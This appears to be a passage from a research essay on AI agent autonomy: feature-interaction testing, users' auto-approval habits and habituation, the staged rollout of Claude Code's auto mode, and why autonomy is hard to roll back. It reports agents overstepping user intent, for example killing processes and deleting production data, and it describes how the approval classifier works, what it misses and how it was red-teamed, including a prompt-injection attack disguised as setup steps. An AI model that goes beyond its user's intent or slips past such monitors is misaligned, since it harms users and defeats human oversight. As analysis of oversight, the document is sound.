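The mail assistant's eight changes form 28 pairs and 56 triples. If a user or administrator can turn each change on or off separately, the doubling rule gives 256 configurations. Reviewers who assess one release at a time see nine of these, from version 0 to version 8.

The nine configurations reviewed are also poorly chosen. Two switches have four possible settings (both off, both on, and either one on alone), so the 28 pairs have 112 settings in total. Because each release only adds a feature, reviewers never see a later feature on while an earlier one is off. They therefore miss one setting per pair, or 28 in all, and half of the 448 settings for groups of three switches. Six well-chosen configurations would cover all 112 pair settings.

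The omission matters because some features restrain an agent as well as enabling it. A user who turns memory off for privacy but leaves background running on has an assistant that works at night without remembering whom she told it never to contact. The omission would not matter in Spera's model, where capabilities only extend what a system can reach. A safe set of capabilities then remains safe if one is removed, so a reviewer could test version 8 alone.

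Software engineers have a partial answer called combinatorial or t-way testing. The tester builds a short list of configurations in which every possible combination of settings for any t switches appears at least once. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US standards institute, covers any three of ten on/off switches in 13 tests, while an exhaustive test would need 1,024. With two switches removed, the same list would cover the mail assistant's eight. At 500 runs per configuration, testing would take 6,500 runs instead of 128,000.

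The method assumes that a combination of only a few conditions can trigger most faults. NIST gathered evidence on this from several kinds of software. The table shows the cumulative share of failures that testers could trigger with a given number of conditions.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
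| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing each feature alone would have missed between a third and five-sixths of these failures. Testing all pairs would have caught most of them, and no failure needed more than six conditions. But Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo note in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that only 109 of 342 medical device recall records contained enough detail to count the conditions.

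It is uncertain how far the pattern holds for AI agents. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. This includes an agent that stores a note in March and acts on it in June. Testers also need to know what the right result is, which is easy for a database query but hard for a night's worth of emails. Pairwise testing would have missed all 18 failures in Zhang and colleagues' study that needed three updates to occur.

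Counting only the eight switches understates the problem, because what an agent has stored can also interact. Zhang and colleagues count the possible combinations across memory, instructions and tools. With n items in each, there are 3n² + n³ combinations, or 9,200 when n is 20. Adding one item to any of the three then creates another 440. Nobody runs a release review when an assistant saves a note, yet each note adds combinations that could go wrong.

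Testing the whole scaffold after each update reduced failures in the banking tasks from 22 to six. Some remained because a test run reveals only the interactions that happen to occur during it. Checking every action as the agent worked left one failure and added about 104 seconds per task. Zhang and colleagues' monitor keeps a map of which items might affect one another and checks an action only when a mapped combination becomes active. It left two failures, examined about a third of the actions and added 32.5 seconds.

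## How users loosen approval between releases

Like saved notes, users' approval habits can change what an assistant does without a release review. Users turn off permission prompts, save rules that answer later prompts automatically, and read the remaining prompts less carefully. In each case the agent does more without a person deciding the step, although the developer has released nothing new. The best evidence comes from coding agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API for its February 2026 study.

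### Auto-approval rises with experience

For that study, Anthropic used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but could see only single actions by agents that customers had built on its models.

Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions, which Anthropic took as a sign of steadily growing trust. In roughly the same period, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, to over 45 minutes.

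Part of the rise may reflect who stays with the product. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic adds that some people may be changing the default prompts to suit a preference they already had.

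Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It therefore advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and argues that what matters is whether someone is in a position to intervene.

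Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this reading. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in the largest group (32%) the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. These users were paying attention. But preventing a harmful action was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input in any case.

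An interruption can also come too late, because a person who is monitoring may notice an action only after it has happened, whereas refusing a prompt prevents the action. Programmers can often test a change and undo it before anyone else depends on it, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes software unusually easy to supervise. But the mail assistant's user can't recall a message that a customer has already read.

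### What users do with prompts and settings

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace approval prompts by default. At the same time, it reported that users had approved 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule letting shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a program can do almost anything a command can. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, a pace that would add about four points between monthly releases.

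62% of users had used the mode that bypasses approval prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, warns that such choices "silently widen the trusted surface". One click on a routine request can approve many later requests that the user never sees.

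A 97% approval rate could come from careful review if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans shows that users do not accept whatever the product puts in front of them, but it is not a clean test, because a plan offers more to disagree with and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, people tend to most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. However, approving a plan does not protect against an action that departs from it.

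The earlier figure of 93% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and *How we contain Claude across products* repeats it as "roughly 93%". Refusals were rare in both measurements, but the 93% and 97% approval rates are not comparable, so the apparent fall in refusals from 7% to 3% is not evidence of a trend. Anthropic gives no period for the 93% and does not explain which prompts it counted. The mix of prompts also changes. Anthropic's sandbox cut their number by 84%, and every saved rule removes prompts that the user who saved it would probably have approved.

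### Habituation and complacency

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested its effect on how people respond to permission warnings in a three-week field experiment. The researchers built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps each weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions ruled out any app that asked to charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record audio at any time or sell browsing data, and participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before they began.

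The 102 participants analyzed saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, the rate of refusing forbidden permissions fell from 87% to 55% over three weeks. The rate fell only to 76% in a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the 21-point gap must come largely from how the warnings looked. A new colour or animation gives no information about an app's safety. The gap therefore helps to rule out earned trust as the explanation, in which participants relaxed because nothing bad happened after they accepted a risky app.

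Coding agents can produce far more prompts than that app store did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and found that 80 involved auto-approval. It describes users who turned prompts off to avoid facing hundreds in a session. Prompts that gave too little information were a factor in 31 reports, including some of those 80. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt carefully would not help much.

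Automation complacency is a different problem that arises when people monitor a machine that usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine checked for system faults. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. People were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability was constant.

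*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which reviews this research, reports complacency among experts as well as novices, and more often with highly reliable systems. This matters for Anthropic's claim that users shift from approving to monitoring. Habituation weakens approval, and users who switch to monitoring depend on an ability that tends to decline as the agent improves. Anthropic itself calls monitoring fallible, because users need enough skill and attention to notice when an agent goes off course, and it expects monitoring to work less well for teams of agents.

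*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% admitted that they had become less careful about requests over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. The paper also found that 20.6% approved requests by default and 31.8% supervised an agent less once it had performed reliably. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

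Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. That weakens the case for version 5 of the mail assistant, which lets users save rules for actions they keep approving, because users who have stopped reading the prompts will also keep approving them.

### When the user in the review no longer exists

Reviewers approved version 3 of the mail assistant because it would send messages only after the user confirmed them. That reason depended on how people would use the software as well as how it worked, so it can stop being true if users change their behavior, even if the software stays the same.

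Suppose the assistant attempts 1,000 harmful actions across all its users, and reviewers expect users to refuse 87% of them, as Vance's participants did at the start. Then 130 go through. If the refusal rate falls to 55%, 450 go through, about 3.5 times as many, without any new release. Five successive releases that each raised risk by 25% would multiply it by only 3.1. The percentages come from students installing phone apps, so this is an illustration, not a forecast for any agent.

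Comparing the new version with the previous one will not reveal that users have loosened approval if testers run both with default settings and assume an attentive user. Comparing it with a fixed baseline has the same weakness unless the test reproduces the rules and modes that people actually use. Reviewers approved a system in which a person checks each command, but a user who has allowed every shell command no longer does those checks.

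Users' loss of attention can also become a reason for the next increase in autonomy. Version 6 replaces prompts with an automated check on the grounds that users accept nearly every prompt anyway. This may be true, and the check may well be safer than an inattentive user. But reviewers who compare the check only with how people use the prompts now are treating reduced attention as the baseline. They should also compare it with the careful user that the approvals of versions 1, 3 and 4 depended on.

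### Whether the trust is earned

The benign explanation is that users loosen approval because they have learned what the agent does well. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, also links longer runs to skilled users. Each instruction from a person who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions at intermediate level or above ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent. A session can also succeed at its task while doing damage elsewhere.

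Users also consider risk to some extent when granting approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the actions they still had to approve, and the study found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of other developers). Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review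 more often for six of the seven kinds of action.

If trust followed the agent's record on particular kinds of work, autonomy should depend heavily on the task. In Wu and colleagues' data, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. This weakens the benign explanation but doesn't rule it out. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from developers who trust an agent with different tasks for good reasons. The answers are also self-reported, and a single survey can't show whether anyone changed how much autonomy they allowed.

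A better test would show users with different levels of experience a few approval requests that look dangerous but are harmless. If experienced users' trust is earned, they should approve routine requests faster but still refuse the ones that look dangerous. If they have stopped reading, they should refuse fewer of both. In Anthropic's controlled study, 1,053 paid testers stopped only about one in seven planted dangerous commands, which suggests inattention, but they were not working on their own projects.

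Records of the same users over time would also help distinguish habituation from earned trust. Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, so habituated users should refuse more prompts after a break. Users whose trust is earned should not, because a break gives them no new reason to distrust the agent. They should instead tighten their settings after a serious mistake, and return to closer checking when a new model or tool makes their past experience less relevant. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions over time, so it could look for both patterns, but the approval and settings figures it published in August are totals.

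## How autonomy features move from opt-in preview to default setting

Version 6 of the mail assistant, which replaces permission prompts with an automated check, reaches every user in one release. Developers often spread such a change over months. They give a few users a limited preview, then let anyone turn the feature on. Later they ask the remaining users whether they want to switch. They then make the feature the default for new sessions, first for individuals and small teams and finally for large organisations. The feature may hardly change along the way, but a user who does nothing keeps the prompts at the opt-in stage and loses them once the default switches.

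### Claude Code's auto mode, March to October 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on March 24 as a research preview for the Team plan. Developers had to enable it with a command and then select it, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic's engineers called it a substantial improvement for people who had turned all prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action.

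In early June, Anthropic opened auto mode to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, but they had to change a setting first. A July release removed that step (Classmethod, *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207*, 2026), and the feature became generally available on July 10. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Anthropic told users who had already chosen another default that they might get a one-time prompt to switch.

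Auto mode stayed opt-in for enterprise and API customers for another six weeks so that administrators could review the change. On September 28, Anthropic extended the default to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider, according to its changelog. Administrators can still choose a different starting mode or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in manual mode.

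On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for them, but gave no date. Enterprise customers already had auto mode as the default in Claude Code.

Ganglani (2026) complained in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that the universal default had arrived quietly. The September change was one line in a long changelog, but Anthropic had announced the plan in August.

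| Stage | Date in 2026 | Who gets auto mode | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | March 24 | Team users who enable it | Error rates on three sets of actions |
| Wider opt-in | June to July | Anyone who selects it | The March figures |
| Default for new sessions, with a prompt to switch | August 14 | Pro, Max and Team users who have not chosen another mode | A study of testers, a review of flagged sessions and two outside tests |
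| Default for organisations | September 28 | Remaining Claude Code users, unless they or an administrator chose otherwise | The August figures |
| Default in other apps | Late October | Pro, Max and Team users of most Claude apps | The August figures, which cover only Claude Code |

Anthropic also changed what it compared auto mode against. In March, its engineers presented auto mode mainly as an alternative to having no prompts at all. By August, the company was testing whether it was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Neither comparison includes users who review prompts carefully, though they also got the new default.

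The October step had the least direct evidence to support it. Anthropic said it had used the Claude Code findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published data came from coding, where mistakes are easier to undo than in email.

On September 29, some scripted runs, which have no person at the keyboard, also began to start in auto mode, but a later version returned them to manual mode. In manual mode, Claude Code denies any action in these runs that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed on November 12 that these runs still started in manual mode.

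### How the check decides

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes a fixed order. For each action the agent requests, Claude Code works down this list and stops at the first step that settles the matter:

1. It applies the user's own rules for allowing, refusing or asking about an action. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one covering any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
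2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory, with exceptions such as protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow the action. This covers shell commands, web requests, outside tools and the creation of sub-agents.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer route or asks the user.

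In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-token verdict, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the classifier evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the classifier, and text from a hostile web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks context, so if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. A separate filter scans incoming content for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

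Users can also set limits in conversation, such as by telling the agent not to publish anything yet. The classifier looks for these limits in the transcript each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises writing a permanent rule when users need a guarantee.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. The limit matters most when an agent keeps trying after a block. If each harmful attempt had an independent 11% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass about 30% of the time. In March, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end at these limits because nobody would be there to ask. Under the current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the run continue.

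Anthropic has changed the check in other ways too. The March rules blocked changes sent straight to a project's main branch, but the current rules allow them in the repository the agent is working in, subject to checks on the content. Anthropic has also added blocks, including one on requesting credentials from a cloud server. In October it introduced mods, pieces of code that alter how Claude Code behaves. Since November 9, mods written by Claude have turned on in auto mode without the user being asked. An organisation that assessed auto mode in spring would need to reassess it to know what it is running now.

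### The evidence that the check is safer

The March figures show the trade-off between interruptions and missed dangers. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. The full check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real actions, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

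For the August decision, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, so having a typical tester review the commands the classifier allowed would have added very little protection.

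A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

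Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had held back. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Holding some attacks back was a good precaution, because the improvement on them shows that Anthropic had not merely patched the examples it was given.

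Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, and all 720 attempts failed. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials than to 720, and zero successes in 72 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

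The newer Claude models also resisted nearly all these attacks without the classifier. With every prompt and check turned off, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time. The test therefore provides strong evidence about the models but little about what the classifier adds. The check in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, seems to have made more difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review mode on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

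### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The tester study is convincing about inattentive reviewers. Fatigue reduced the share of dangerous commands testers caught from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even 17% is low for people who had barely started, and these testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. In Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment, participants who had learned explicit rules refused 87% of forbidden permissions at the start, close to auto mode's 89%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the classifier's advantage clearly depends on which reviewers it replaces.

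The dangerous commands were also obvious. Agents more often overstep in ways that look like reasonable problem-solving, and the March classifier missed 17% of such actions. Anthropic has since improved the check, but the August announcement gives no new miss rate for them.

Comparing harm rates among flagged sessions can also mislead if the pipeline flags one mode more often than the other. Suppose it flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions run longer. Out of 100,000 sessions of each type, it would flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would look much safer among flagged sessions but be slightly worse overall. These flagging rates are invented, and Anthropic did not publish the real ones with its results. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups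 may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing.

### Harm per action and total harm

Even a fair comparison of the two modes doesn't settle whether the switch reduces harm, because total harm is the number of actions multiplied by the average harm per action. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and two in every thousand cause harm, its user suffers two harmful actions a week. Suppose auto mode halves the rate to one in a thousand but lets the agent work through the night, so that it takes 3,000 actions a week. The user then suffers three harmful actions a week instead of two.

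The same arithmetic gives a break-even point, the factor by which dangerous attempts would have to grow to cancel the benefit of the check. Auto mode let 11% of dangerous commands through in the tester study. The last row below uses the refusal rate from the start of Vance and colleagues' experiment.

| What auto mode replaces | Dangerous commands let through before | Growth that cancels the benefit |
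|---|---|---|
| No prompts or checks | 100% | 9.1 times |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | 7.8 times |
| A reviewer who refuses 87% | 13% | 1.2 times |

For someone who approves prompts as the testers did, Anthropic's auto mode would be worse only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous actions, but for a careful reviewer even a small increase would make it worse.

There is little published evidence on how much activity grows. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes for review. If dangerous attempts grew in proportion, a user like the testers would keep most of the benefit, while the careful user would lose all of it. But finished changes are a poor measure of attempts, and keen users may have adopted auto mode first. Some people's use clearly grows by much more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*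 quotes a customer who left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and thought only auto mode made this possible.

A company may reasonably accept three harmful actions instead of two if it gets three times as much work done. But it still has to decide how much total harm to accept, even when the rate of harm per action has fallen.

### Anthropic's reasons and Willison's response

Anthropic's best argument for auto mode is that many users had already given up the protection of the permission prompts it replaces. Auto mode can add a check for people who bypassed prompts or wrote rules to skip them, because it ignores the broadest rules. Gusto, a software company, adopted it because tired engineers were starting to bypass permissions altogether, and auto mode's classifier has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of the company's sessions. Anthropic also uses auto mode internally,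 where it stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly two thousand computing units.

Responding to the March launch, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber similarly argued that a check that missed 17% was still a meaningful improvement, because the realistic alternative for many users was no control at all. It still called for fixed limits beneath the check, such as lists of permitted tools.

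Willison wrote in August that he "absolutely" believed auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it would have let through. He worries more about deliberate attacks than accidents. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. Every step looks like normal setup, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would stop the attack.

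He prefers to run the agent in a sandbox, where it has no access to data or tools that could do harm. That would limit the damage even when the classifier is wrong, and it works whether or not anyone reads prompts. But a sandbox takes effort to maintain because, as Anthropic's engineers observed, each new capability has to be configured in it. This helps explain why a classifier is easier to make the default. Even with the classifier, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

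### Other features on the same path

Anthropic has moved other features through these stages faster. In September 2026 it merged ordinary chat with Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, on the Pro and Max plans, and on October 23 it extended the merger to Enterprise (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). Users no longer choose between a chat and an agent before they begin. A conversation can move into a cloud session that runs code and keeps working after the user closes the laptop.

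For existing Team customers, the merged version turned on by default on December 1 unless an owner had kept it off or the organisation had disabled cloud code execution. According to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, the separate version will close on February 1, 2027, and its remaining users will move to the merged version automatically. Most of these organisations can therefore delay the switch by only two months.

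A new version of projects, which lets users hand Claude a stream of related work in one conversation, moved even faster. Anthropic's *Release notes* announced it on November 30 as a beta that owners could turn on, and said it would start turning on by default for eligible Team organisations on December 9. Nine days is little time to learn from the opt-in stage, at least from these customers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT's memory more slowly. It began testing the feature with a small share of users in February 2024, opened it to all Plus subscribers that April, and had extended it to free users by September. Users could turn it off in settings. In April 2025, OpenAI expanded memory well beyond the saved notes of the first version by also letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations.

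Some changes skip the early stages. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which the agent could ask the user for direction and then carry on without it if the user did not answer within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, called this a "misfeature" that surprised users.

Other autonomy features have stayed at an early stage. On October 21, Anthropic opened a proactive agent to US subscribers on a waiting list (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Claude Code's bypass mode, which turns off the prompts and the classifier, remains opt-in, and a project's settings files cannot switch it on.

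### What a default does to people's choices

Research on defaults suggests that the last steps matter most. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with the preselected option. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. By a common conversion, that would raise the share of people using a feature from 30% to about 60%. Results varied widely, and two studies found the opposite.

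Defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices and when people saw the preselected option as a recommendation or as the status quo. Auto mode fits all three. Anthropic publicly argues that it is safer, and new users have had no other default. The studies predate today's AI agents, and programmers who often change their settings may be harder to influence, so the size of the effect in Claude Code is uncertain.

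Before the August 14 switch in default, people had to choose auto mode, so its use was some evidence of trust. Afterwards, many people will be in auto mode because they never opened the settings, so a rise in use will not show that they trust it more.

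## Why autonomy is rarely withdrawn once users depend on it

Users may object if Anthropic takes away auto mode, even if they never chose it. Withdrawing or restricting a capability that users already have is harder than deciding not to ship it, even when the risk is the same. Staged release depends on being able to roll capabilities back.

### Why giving up a feature costs more than never having it

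Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups ended up with either a mug or money, so the gap came from already owning the mug. Similarly, a person who would have declined an assistant that sends email unsupervised may refuse to give it up after using it for a month.

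Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current arrangement, adds to the effect. Neither bias is universal. The economist John List found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia showed little loss aversion of this kind. Companies that often replace their software may therefore be less attached to a feature than individual users are.

Other burdens of withdrawing autonomy are real, and they grow with use. Suppose the mail assistant takes 15 actions a day when its owner stops approving them, and each permission prompt takes 20 seconds to answer. If the prompts came back, answering them would take five minutes a day. A year later the assistant takes 300 actions a night, and answering the prompts would take 100 minutes every morning. By then the owner may have taken on more clients or decided not to replace a colleague who left.

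The protest over GPT-4o shows how people build routines around an AI product. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5, and users objected under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of their posts. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work processes built around the model, and 27% described emotional attachment. One person who used the model as a creative partner called its loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. The posts also document changed routines but not staffing cuts, so the argument about staffing cuts rests on reasoning alone.

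Each increase in autonomy can also make others harder to withdraw. If the developer restores permission prompts in version 8 of the mail assistant, the overnight runs added in version 4 will stall at the first prompt. If it removes the memory added in version 1, it will ship a combination of features that no release review has tested, so a rollback needs its own review.

### Programmers who avoid working without AI

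Dependence on AI tools spoiled an experiment by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. METR wanted to measure how much these tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. Participants listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In METR's first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

A second study began that August and gathered more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. This time, between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A growing number of programmers refused to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

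METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The 30–50% figure is a share of programmers, not of tasks. It measures reluctance and doesn't show that anyone had lost the ability to do the work.

Programmers' reluctance to give up AI may well be reasonable. Those who took part in both studies took an estimated 18% less time with AI in the second, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR believes the true benefit is larger, because participants withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. But its first study found that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, so wanting to keep a tool is weak evidence of how much it helps.

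To measure what users would lose in a rollback, a developer needs people who are willing to work without the feature. These people become harder to recruit as the feature spreads.

### Whether skill fades, and whether it returns

A rollback hands decisions back to people who may be out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres used the system only on some days, and the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those in the three months after.

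In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they began using the system and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but a heavier workload is harder to rule out as a cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully even without AI, and the study had no data on how long each inspection took. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

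The Polish figures also show how a falling baseline can make a new feature look better than it is. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI seemed to help. The rate with AI was still lower than the original unaided rate of 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. If using a tool makes people worse at working without it, comparing the tool with their current unaided work will exaggerate both its value and the harm of withdrawing it.

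It is unclear whether the loss of skill lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

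The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. Their study could have missed a modest effect, since some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. It also counted larger polyps instead of confirmed adenomas. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

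Loss of skill is a plausible obstacle to withdrawing autonomy, but the evidence for it is weak. The result also may not apply to people supervising an email agent, because that work depends more on judgment than on trained visual skill.

### Revenue, rivals and harm that never happens

According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a company that restricts an AI model after release can break its customers' products and damage its own reputation. Revenue stops during the outage, and some customers may leave for good. The company may also face legal claims if its contracts don't reserve the right to withdraw a service.

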